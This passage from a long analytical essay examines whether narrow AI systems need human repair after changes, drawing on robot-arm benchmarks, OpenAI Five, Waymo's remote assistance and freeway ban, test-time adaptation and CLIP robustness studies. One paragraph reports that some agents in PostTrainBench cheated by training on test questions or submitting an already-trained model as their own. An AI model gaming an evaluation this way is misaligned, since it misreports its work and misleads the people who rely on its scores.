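All of these are changes of context except the rewording, which arguably changes nothing, since the robot still has to do the same thing. Not all of them are small; some camera changes doubled the distance to the scene. But the results for the arm's starting pose support the first premise well, because a person who starts with an elbow bent differently has no trouble picking up a bowl.

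The better models seemed to cope fairly well with new wording. Fei and colleagues suspected that the words had little effect on the models, and tested this by deleting the instruction. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object tasks. The researchers then asked for a different item in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original item.

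Zhou and colleagues reported similar behaviour. The arm made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with meaningless letters, and it still tried to grasp the target object at its usual place after they removed it. According to a summary in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), π0 succeeded in 92.3% of their original tasks and 90.5% of those with reworded instructions, but in none of those with rearranged objects or a new task.

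Two of these four numbers are unreliable. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released LIBERO-PRO code gave the models the original instruction even when the test called for a reworded or new one. So the 90.5% may show only that π0 can do the original task with the original instruction, and a robot given the old instruction could hardly be expected to do the new task. Chen and colleagues corrected the code and tested two newer models, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. The table again gives percentages of successful attempts. "Swapped" means that objects have exchanged places, and "new task" means that the instruction is for a different task.

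| Task group | π0.5, swapped | π0.5, new task | GR00T-N1.7, swapped | GR00T-N1.7, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 46.6 | 53.0 | 1.2 | 51.4 |
| Object | 18.2 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Goal | 34.2 | 21.2 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| Long | 9.4 | 17.0 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

Every score is at least 42 percentage points below the same model's score on the original tasks, though the models keep some of their performance on new tasks.

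### How the models use the instruction

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested the same weakness with their own set of new instructions for familiar scenes. π0.5 carried out the new instruction 13.2% of the time and the task it had learned for that scene 60.9% of the time. When the researchers removed the familiar target from one group of scenes, the average success rate of three models on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

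With no instruction at all, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of attempts at the ordinary LIBERO tasks, and π0.5 in 51.7%. Both scored only about 10% in the Goal group, where all ten tasks take place in the same scene, so a model without an instruction can only guess and will be right about one time in ten. In the other groups, the scene usually reveals the task. The instruction was therefore redundant in training, and a model could learn to choose its movements from the picture alone.

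Chen and colleagues argue that π0.5 doesn't simply ignore language. They classified 381 of its runs under changed conditions. The arm repeated the original task in 52%, carried out some other task from its training in 15%, and mixed familiar movements in a few. It did what the new situation required, or nearly so, in 27%, and moved incoherently in only 4%. For example, when told to put a plate rather than a bowl on the cabinet, it could still put the bowl there with a clean movement. The instruction seems to select one of the routines the model already knows, and the camera input then guides the details of the movement. In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and shifted the one now in the target's old place. Each time, the arm accurately followed the shifted object, though it was the wrong one.

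The demonstrations explain this. In most of them, the same sentence always went with nearly the same arrangement of objects, so the instruction alone was enough to determine the movement. A model that links sentences to movements fits this data as well as one that finds the named object and reaches for it, so the training was underspecified. An input for the task specification is of little use unless training makes it necessary, as KataGo's training did. The komi varied independently of the stones, so the network could predict the winner of a close game only by using the komi.

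To create that need, Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement, mostly by mirroring the scene. They trained π0.5 with and without these additions for the same number of steps. With the additions, average success rose from 36% to 59% with swapped objects and from 21% to 28% with new tasks. They also trained a real robot arm on either 400 demonstrations with a single layout or 400 spread over four layouts. When objects were in positions that neither set contained, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts after training on one layout and in 30 of 40 after training on four. The latter figure rose to 35 when each training step also paired matching demonstrations from different layouts.

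Besides variety, the model needs visual cues that show which movement is correct. When the researchers first mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in roughly the same parts of the image while the correct movement changed. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

### Robot models from 2026

Newer models cope much better with changes that don't alter the task. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports success rates of 98.2% on the original LIBERO tasks and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for a model fine-tuned only on the official demonstrations. With a changed starting pose, the model succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 6.6% for π0. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements remained difficult. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.8% on LIBERO and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus for another model, ABot-M0.

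These models also score well on reworded instructions: 91.2% for ΔWAM, 83.9% for ABot-M0 and 77.6% for the model in *APT* (2026), which first trains the movement-control part separately. But a model can also do well on this test while ignoring the instruction, and *RoboSeed* warns that a good score doesn't demonstrate an understanding of language.

Rearranged objects and new tasks are a better test, and results on them are mixed. PatchWAM, the model presented in *An Action Is Worth One Patch*, succeeds in 98.4% of the original tasks but only 8.8% with objects in new positions and 5.0% with new tasks. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports much higher success rates of 20 to 58% with swapped objects and 31 to 58% with new tasks, depending on the task group. A model that had received the old instructions could hardly have completed the new tasks so often, so the fault in the LIBERO-PRO code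 probably doesn't affect these scores.

The comparison may understate π0.5's performance, however. *Video Prediction Policy 2* lists π0.5 at 1 to 2% on new tasks, citing another paper, while Chen and colleagues measured 11 to 53% with the right instructions. With their figures for π0.5, the newer model still has a large lead on new tasks, about 48% to 26% averaged over the four groups. Its results show that the losses reported in 2025 were not a fixed limit of such systems, but it still fails about half of the new tasks.

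### Where the tolerated changes end

The second premise is too strong for changes that designers have prepared for. KataGo trained on 11 board sizes, 13 values of komi (leaving out the rare extremes) and 4 combinations of the other rules, which makes 572 versions of Go. Nobody has to repair it when a user switches between them. The human work came earlier, when Wu chose what to vary, but he did it once, whereas training a separate program for each version, as DeepMind did for versions of chess, would have taken 572 training runs.

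Outside the range they were prepared for, these systems again need people to change them and train them further. Wu's original KataGo network could play on boards no smaller than 9 by 9. By the time Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, its default training went down to 7 by 7, because people had changed the settings and trained it further. The office robot needs someone to add a feature for spills, and then it has to learn new successor features for every policy.

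The changes a robot arm tolerates can closely match those in its training data. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and its success with new camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The demonstrations did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success with new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Chen and colleagues varied where the bowl had to go, but every instruction in the Spatial group still mentioned a bowl. With new destinations, the retrained model mistakenly put the bowl in the old place in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. When the instruction named a different object, it still picked up the bowl.

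KataGo's users can at least tell which changes it accepts, because komi and board size are explicit settings with a known range. An instruction in ordinary language has no visible limits. The robot accepts "put the plate on the cabinet" as readily as any sentence from its training, and if it then smoothly moves the bowl instead, only someone watching will know that it needs more training.

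## Who restores performance: human reconfiguration and automatic adaptation

The hospitals that tuned Epic's sepsis model and the researchers who retrained robot arms did very different amounts of work. The second premise is a much stronger claim if narrow systems usually need rebuilding than if they only need a setting adjusted. The table orders repairs by how much human work they require.

| Repair | What people do | What it fixes | What it leaves |
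|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | check recent outputs against correct answers | nothing, but they can stop using the system | the whole loss |
| Moving a threshold | choose a new cut-off | too many false alarms, or too many missed cases | wrong probabilities |
| Recalibrating | fit one or two numbers that correct the model's probabilities | probabilities that are all too high or too low | a poor ranking of cases |
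| Fine-tuning | label new cases, train further, test again | unfamiliar inputs, changed answers | anything the design can't represent |
| Redesigning | change the inputs, outputs or structure, then train | tasks that were impossible for the old design | whatever the designers still didn't foresee |

Detecting a drop in performance can take a lot of work, even though detection alone doesn't fix the problem. For example, if a test's sensitivity is about 90%, a clinic needs roughly 140 patients known to have the disease to measure it to within 5 percentage points. If 2% of the clinic's patients have the disease, it has to confirm the diagnoses of about 7,000 people to find that many.

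Recalibration is cheap by comparison. A common method changes each probability $p$ to $p'$ by

$$\operatorname{logit}(p') = a \cdot \operatorname{logit}(p) + b.$$

For a pure label shift, $a = 1$ and $b$ depends only on the disease's old and new prevalence. For the diagnostic test that moved from a clinic with 20% prevalence to one with 2%, the correction multiplies every patient's odds by (1/49) ÷ (1/4) = 4/49, which lowers the probability of disease after a positive result from 69% to the correct 16%. As long as $a$ is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it can't restore a model's lost ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones.

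How much work fine-tuning takes depends mostly on how hard the labels are to get. A hospital that records which patients develop sepsis already has them, but someone has to demonstrate each new movement to a robot arm. People have to redesign the system when the old one can't represent what they now want.

Kriuk argues that outsiders rarely see the work engineers do to restore a model's performance. In the typical case he describes, the performance of a model in commercial use drifts until an alert goes off. An engineer finds that the data have changed, adjusts how the inputs are prepared, retrains the model, retunes a few settings and releases it again. The published description of the model mentions none of this. His account sounds plausible, but he gives no figures for how often this happens.

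### Surgery on OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, went through one of the best-documented series of redesigns. In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend their bases, and the publisher, Valve, keeps changing the items, map and rules. OpenAI trained the program from June 2018 to April 2019 by having copies of it play one another. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* how they continued the same training run through all the changes, using a set of techniques they call surgery.

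A neural network has a fixed list of inputs. When Valve adds an item, or the engineers decide to tell the network when certain monsters will appear, the list gets longer and the old parameters no longer fit. Starting again from random parameters would waste months of training. Surgery enlarges the network so that it initially plays just as before. Suppose one unit in the network calculates $y = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ and the engineers add an input $x_3$. They give it a weight of zero:

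$$y = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 0 \cdot x_3.$$

The output is the same as before for any value of $x_3$. If the new input turns out to be useful, further training moves its weight away from zero.

Some operations could only be approximate. When the engineers doubled the size of the network's memory, they started the new weights at small random numbers, as large as possible without noticeably harming play. Starting them at zero would have made the new units identical, and training could never have made them differ. The engineers also had no clean way to remove an input, so they left obsolete inputs in the network and gave them constant values.

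New features could also cause trouble after the operation. When the engineers first let the network decide when to use "buyback", which revives a dead hero for a price, it used buyback badly. Because both sides in the training games did so, its overall strategy began to adjust to games full of bad buybacks. The engineers learned to introduce such changes gradually, raising the share of training games with the new feature from 0% to 100% and going back if the program's skill dropped.

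Berner and colleagues count "over twenty" surgeries, though their list of successful surgeries and major changes has only 15 dated entries after the start of training, some of which combine several changes. Only three of the 15 are new versions of Dota 2. Most of the others gave the network more information or let it use more of the game, so they extended the system's abilities rather than repairing a loss. Some game updates also caused little disruption, because the old policy played well enough in the new version to adapt smoothly as training continued. This counts against the first premise for those updates. Eight days after one update, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0.

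To measure how much time and computation surgery had saved, the researchers trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final setup. This took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, compared with ten months and 770 petaflop/s-days for OpenAI Five. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day. These figures cover only the updating of parameters, which was about 30% of the cost. The researchers roughly estimate that restarting after each of twenty changes would have taken 40 months. At Rerun's rate, this would have used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, four times as much as OpenAI Five. They admit that they would probably have made fewer changes if each one had required a restart.

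Rerun also won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Surgery preserved the program's existing skill, but the program stopped improving at a lower level than one trained from scratch.

### Waymo's engineers and remote staff

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, combines several kinds of repair. Before it opens in a new city, it maps the streets and tests its cars with human specialists on board. It also introduces driving abilities area by area. By November 2026 it had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

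Remote staff help individual cars when the driving software cannot choose an action with confidence. According to SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that these workers, some of them in the Philippines, guide the cars but do not drive them. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* reports that they can suggest a path or a lane, which the car's software then has to act on. This help gets one car moving but leaves the driving system unchanged, much as the physician who worked around MYCIN's advice on cholera left MYCIN unchanged, so the next car in the same position may need the same help.

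On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some Waymo robotaxis stopped in the street. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the requests piled up. Cars waiting for an answer added to the jams, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

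CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections, and that about 70 workers were available at any one time to help the whole fleet. That is under 1% of the number of dark traffic lights crossed, so the cars mostly coped, assuming few cases went unreported. Seventy workers may be enough when cars get stuck one at a time for unrelated reasons, but in a power cut many cars need help at once. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately.

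Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, disagreed with those who wanted more human control. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that regulators had caused the problem by requiring one. Waymo's account partly supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the power cut, it sent every car an update with information about regional outages so that the cars would proceed more decisively. Human help was the bottleneck in this case, but people still had to diagnose the problem and write the update.

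A repair to Waymo's driverless cars also failed. The company stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after cars had driven into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeway rides gradually returned from late July. Then three cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and another tried to get past police who were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Nusca (2026) reports in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, and that the ban will last until Waymo can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

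The company reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. So a system can do very well on average and still mishandle one uncommon condition, even after its makers have tried to fix it. The second premise is that people are needed to repair the system, and the freeway case suggests that their efforts are sometimes not enough.

### Adjusting to new inputs without labels

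A system that restores its own performance must first detect that something has changed. Drift detectors usually compare recent inputs with those from training and raise an alarm when the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Kriuk proposes judging them by the share of real changes they detect, the delay before the system responds, and how often they raise false alarms. These goals conflict. A program that checks 100 inputs every day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, will raise about one false alarm a day. Requiring a larger difference before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms, but the program would take longer to detect a gradual change.

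Inputs also don't show whether a change matters. A detector that monitors patients' readings would miss a hospital's switch to a new definition of sepsis. One that monitors the screen in Breakout would flag red bricks, even though they didn't lower PPO's score.

Test-time adaptation goes further and changes the model's parameters during use, without any correct answers. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods, Tent, in 2021. It relies on the fact that a classifier tends to be right more often when it is confident, and it works on batches of new inputs:

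1. Freeze all the parameters except those in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. These are usually less than 1% of the total.
2. For each signal $x$, calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the new batch, and replace the signal with $\gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$. If every photograph is darker than before, this step alone removes much of the difference.
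3. Calculate the model's probability $p_k$ for each label $k$, and then the entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which measures how undecided the model is. For two labels, probabilities of 50% and 50% give an entropy of 0.69, and 90% and 10% give 0.33.
4. Shift $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy of the batch.
5. Keep the new values and repeat with the next batch.

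On ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as blur and noise, Tent cut the error rate of a standard model from about 60% to 44%. Nobody labelled a photograph or chose a setting for each type of damage, so this is a counterexample to the second premise for this kind of change.

The weakness is in step 4, because a model can reach the lowest possible entropy by giving the same answer to every input with complete confidence. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on long streams of images in which the damage kept changing. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Simply resetting the model to its original parameters at regular intervals did at least as well as the best of them. Entropy also doesn't measure whether answers are what people want, so if the two labels of a task are swapped, Tent will make the model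 more confident in the wrong answers.

### Learning to adapt, and continuing to learn

Meta-learning prepares a model in advance to learn quickly from a few labelled examples. In the version that Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017, training looks for starting parameters $\theta$ from which one small step of learning already gives good results on many tasks:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\big).$$

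Here $L_i$ is the error on task $i$, and $\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$ are the parameters after one step of training on that task, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Ordinary training would minimise the error before the step. Kriuk points out that the main limit of this approach is its assumption that the tasks in use will resemble those in training. A simulated robot that has practised running at many speeds may quickly learn a new speed, but this training does not prepare it for a broken leg. As with KataGo's board sizes, people choose the range of changes beforehand.

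Continual learning means training on one task after another without starting afresh. Its oldest problem is catastrophic forgetting. Training on a new task changes parameters that the old task depended on, and the new task's error function doesn't penalise worse performance on the old one. Kriuk lists three kinds of remedy: penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most before, mixing old examples into the new training, and giving each task its own part of the network. He adds that these methods typically require a signal that one task has ended and the next has begun, which is rarely available in practice.

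Besides forgetting old tasks, networks can lose the ability to learn new ones. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of ImageNet photograph apart, and measured its accuracy only on the current task. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from up to 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a simpler linear model. More of the network's units had become inactive or redundant, and its parameters had grown large, which slows learning. The researchers prevented most of the loss by continually resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to random values. A similar loss might explain why OpenAI Five ended up weaker than Rerun, though Berner and colleagues didn't test this, and OpenAI Five had also gone through many experimental settings that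 Rerun avoided.

Language models forget too, but how much depends on the method. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on general questions it could answer before. Its score on these questions fell by 89% when they updated all the parameters, and by 11% when they updated only the few memory entries that the new facts activated most. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study notes about a passage and then fine-tuned it on them. The model answered 33.5% of questions about the passage from memory after fine-tuning on the passage alone, and 47% after fine-tuning on the notes. But as they fine-tuned it on more passages, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

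### Planned updates to medical AI

A medical model that keeps changing is hard to regulate, because a regulator's check of its error rate covers only one version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a manufacturer significantly changes an approved device. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead get a predetermined change control plan approved together with the device. It then needs no new submission for a change that the plan covers, as long as it follows the plan.

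The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. For example, the maker of a program that detects diabetic eye disease might plan to support another type of camera. The protocol would specify how many new images the maker will collect, who will label them, and what sensitivity and specificity the retrained program must reach. If the program misses these targets, the maker can't release it under the plan.

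The guidance allows updates that software makes automatically and versions that differ between hospitals. But the device must keep its intended use, so the plans suit changes of context better than changes of task specification. A maker who wanted the eye program to look for a different disease would generally need a new submission. Under such a plan, people do much of their work in advance, deciding which changes to allow and what counts as success, so the plan does not cover a change that nobody foresaw.

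### Where the system ends

Whether a system restored its own performance depends on what counts as part of the system. A company's spam filter might retrain every Monday, without an engineer's involvement, on the messages that users reported during the week. If the system is only the filter, something outside it restored its performance. If the system also includes the retraining program, it adapted by itself. If a system includes the whole company, then even OpenAI's surgery and Waymo's updates were self-repair. Anyone can therefore make the second premise true or false by choosing the boundary after seeing the result. A fair test has to set the boundary beforehand, and a sensible boundary includes everything that runs without a human decision once the change has happened.

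Kriuk would not count the program that retrains every Monday as adaptive. He argues that an automatic tuning pipeline follows a search procedure that people specified in advance, whereas an adaptive system makes decisions from what it infers about the task during use. Yet his definition lets a system keep settings that people chose, provided they are the same for every task, and the Monday program might well meet that condition. The two positions are compatible if adaptation requires the program to respond to the change. A program that retrains when it detects drift meets this requirement. The Monday program does not, because it would retrain even if nothing had changed, though it may work just as well for users.

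Kriuk also proposes a number, the adaptivity index:

$$\alpha = \left(1 - \frac{h}{h_{\max}}\right)\rho,$$

where $h$ is the average number of settings that people must choose for each task, $h_{\max}$ is the number for a specialised system tuned by hand, and $\rho$ is the system's performance as a share of the specialised system's. A system that needs 5 settings instead of 50 and performs 90% as well scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. However, a frozen model that needs no settings and performs 95% as well scores 0.95 without ever adapting. Kriuk excludes such a model in his verbal definition, but the index doesn't. A plain count also treats a moved threshold and a new architecture as one decision each. He suggests weighting the decisions by importance, and concedes that choosing the weights is yet another human decision.

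For the second premise, it is more useful to count human interventions after a change. Tent needs none when photographs become blurred, and KataGo needs none when the komi changes. OpenAI Five needed one about every two weeks, mostly because its designers were extending it. Waymo's fleet needed an update and an unknown number of answers from remote staff because of a power cut. The count should probably leave out feedback that people give while using a system, such as reporting spam, but include labels they produce only to repair it.

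In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler drew the boundary of the system much more widely, describing advanced AI as a collection of services that each do a limited job. Other AI services could do the work of developing a new one, such as gathering data, choosing a design, training and testing. A translation service would not have to teach itself a new language, because a development service could build a translator for that language. Each service could stay narrow while the collection adapted to new demands.

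If development works like this, narrow systems still need repair from outside, but the second premise is wrong to say that humans provide it. One objection is that a service that can build others for tasks nobody foresaw would itself have to be rather general. Drexler's picture would then only move the need for general ability into the development services. Drexler could reply that development also divides into narrow jobs, but whether it does so completely is an empirical question.

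### AI agents that train other models

Language-model agents that write and run code are the closest thing yet to such a development service. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave agents a small language model that had learned only to continue text, a target test, one graphics processor and ten hours. The agents had to find data, choose a training method and improve the model's score without human help. The best agent's models averaged about 23% across the tests, compared with 51% for the developers' own general-purpose versions. But agents could do better than the developers on a narrower target. One agent trained a small Google model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%.

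The developers had far more time and computing power, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents were less skilled. The agents also dated from early 2026, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap. A bigger limitation for the second premise is that the researchers told the agents which model to improve and how they would measure success. In a hospital or on a freeway, noticing that performance has dropped and deciding what now counts as a correct answer can be the harder part of the repair.

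Some of the agents cheated by training the model on the test questions, or by downloading a version that the developers had already trained and submitting it as their own. An agent that repaired a sepsis model this way would report an excellent score, and the hospital would discover the cheating only by testing the model on patient records that the agent could never access.

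## General and specialised models on changed inputs

The third premise is that general systems adapt by themselves. Testing this for changes of context requires a broadly trained model and a narrow one that start out equally good and then face the same change. The best-known comparison of this kind came from image recognition in 2021, when OpenAI presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. In its announcement, *CLIP*, OpenAI criticised standard vision models much as Goertzel did, saying that they are good at only one task and take significant effort to adapt to a new one.

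CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, and the other turns a text $s$ into a list $h(s)$ of the same length. Training adjusts both networks on batches of captioned pictures so that $g(x)\cdot h(s)$ is large when picture and caption belong together and small when they don't. To sort photographs of fruit, a user writes one caption per category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP picks the category $j$ with the largest $g(x)\cdot h(s_j)$. The user can switch to a new set of categories by writing new captions, without retraining the networks.

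OpenAI compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. CLIP had used none of those labels, yet both models were right on 76.2% of the ordinary ImageNet test photographs. On ImageNetV2, the newly gathered photographs, ResNet-101 fell to 64.3% and CLIP to 70.1%. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, ResNet-101 scored 37.7% and CLIP 88.9%. (CLIP's score probably rose because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 categories.)

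Since the two models started with equal scores, the gaps of 6 and 51 points are a reasonable estimate of CLIP's effective robustness, its accuracy beyond what an ordinary model with the same starting score would reach. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP as the first method to show substantial effective robustness on all five of the shifted image sets it used. OpenAI kept CLIP's parameters fixed in these tests, so the results measure how much competence a broadly trained model keeps, but not whether it adapts.

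CLIP's advantage did not extend to every kind of change. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models were no more robust than standard ImageNet models on artificially damaged photographs. Wortsman and colleagues found that CLIP was less than 30% accurate before fine-tuning on satellite images and camera-trap photographs from unfamiliar places. The specialised camera-trap network that lost so much accuracy in new forests still scored 36% on its worst collection, though it was tested on different photographs from CLIP.

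### Why CLIP copes better with shifted pictures

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which could have made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. "Contrastive" means that CLIP learns by pulling matching pairs together and pushing mismatched pairs apart.

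| Possible cause | Test | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training pictures | earlier studies that trained models on random subsets | none |
| Captions instead of labels | the same ImageNet photographs with captions or with labels | none |
| Wording of the captions a user supplies | over 100 experiments, some with random words added | no more than from mixing in random guesses |
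| Contrastive training | several contrastive methods, all trained on ImageNet | little or none |
| Choice of training pictures | photographs from the website Flickr instead of ImageNet | large |

To test the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs and these texts with CLIP's method, and another on the photographs and their ordinary labels. For a given accuracy on ImageNet, the two models lost about the same amount of accuracy under most shifts, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness. The caption-trained model labelled only 31.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so this test alone is weak evidence about the effect of captions at CLIP's scale.

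The researchers also tried to match CLIP's robustness without a language model, using about 15 million Flickr pictures on which CLIP-style training was known to produce a robust model. They first trained a network on the pictures alone to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection.

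Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP is robust because its training distribution is more diverse. Their experiments show convincingly that the choice of pictures matters, but not which property of the pictures is responsible. The Flickr and web collections might produce better models because they are varied, or simply because they contain many paintings and sketches. In the second case, ImageNet-R is a shift for ResNet-101 but resembles what CLIP saw in training.

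There was good reason to suspect the second explanation. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures and captions like the one OpenAI had used. It contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's own training set. A CLIP model trained on the web pictures correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate there, but only 35% of those with nothing similar.

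They then retrained CLIP from scratch without the suspicious pictures. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web picture that was more similar than that, so the remaining web pictures were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's are. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures, and CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Ordinary ImageNet models with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so close matches accounted for only around 5 of CLIP's 36 points of advantage.

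But this procedure removed only pictures that closely resembled a test picture. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, a sketch of a cat could stay in the training data and still teach the model how sketches represent fur or ears. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that even after pictures closely resembling those in six test sets were deleted, at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, or around 11 million, were renditions such as sketches.

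This second study tried to remove all renditions. The researchers labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the whole collection. They set the threshold so that about 98% of the pictures accepted as natural were natural. This gave them 57 million natural pictures, mostly photographs, and 16 million renditions. They trained CLIP models on equally large sets that mixed the two kinds in different proportions. They also removed wrongly placed pictures from the test sets. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

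| Training set (57 million pictures) | Natural pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half of its accuracy on them, but it was slightly more accurate on natural pictures than the model trained on random web pictures. The loss therefore can't be due to a generally worse model, or to the number of training pictures, which was the same for both. If a few renditions slipped through the filter, the true effect may be even larger. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so the researchers conjectured that it would also occur with larger ones.

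The two studies by Mayilvahanan's group removed different things from CLIP's training data, which explains why their results seem to conflict. To handle a test sketch, CLIP needs to have seen other sketches, but they don't have to be very similar to the one in the test. This is a kind of generalisation, since a model that handles a sketch of a dog after seeing photographs of dogs and other sketches has combined two things it learned separately. It is more limited, though, than CLIP's first results suggested.

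The 2024 study also has results that favour broad training. On three shifted test sets made up mostly of photographs, including ObjectNet's familiar objects in unusual settings, the model trained only on natural pictures had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full web mixture, so it didn't need sketches to cope with odd angles and backgrounds. Broad training on photographs did little to prepare a model for sketches, but when Mayilvahanan and colleagues gradually added renditions to training sets of natural pictures, the models that started with more natural pictures needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

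### How fine-tuning makes a general model less robust

An engineer who needs a general-purpose model for one task often fine-tunes it on data for that task. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on the five shifted sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%, even though it had seen just as many web pictures as before. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), fine-tuned CLIP models keep some effective robustness, whereas models trained only on ImageNet have none and typically lose more than half of their accuracy on the shifted sets.

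*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this loss can arise. It treats a model as a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of useful properties, followed by a small last layer called the head, which turns those properties into an answer. Full fine-tuning changes both parts, while linear probing trains only a new head. Across ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing in familiar conditions (85% compared with 83%) but less accurate after the shift (59% compared with 66%).

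A small invented example shows the mechanism. Each input has two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the right answer is always $x_1 + x_2$. The model's answer is

$$v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2),$$

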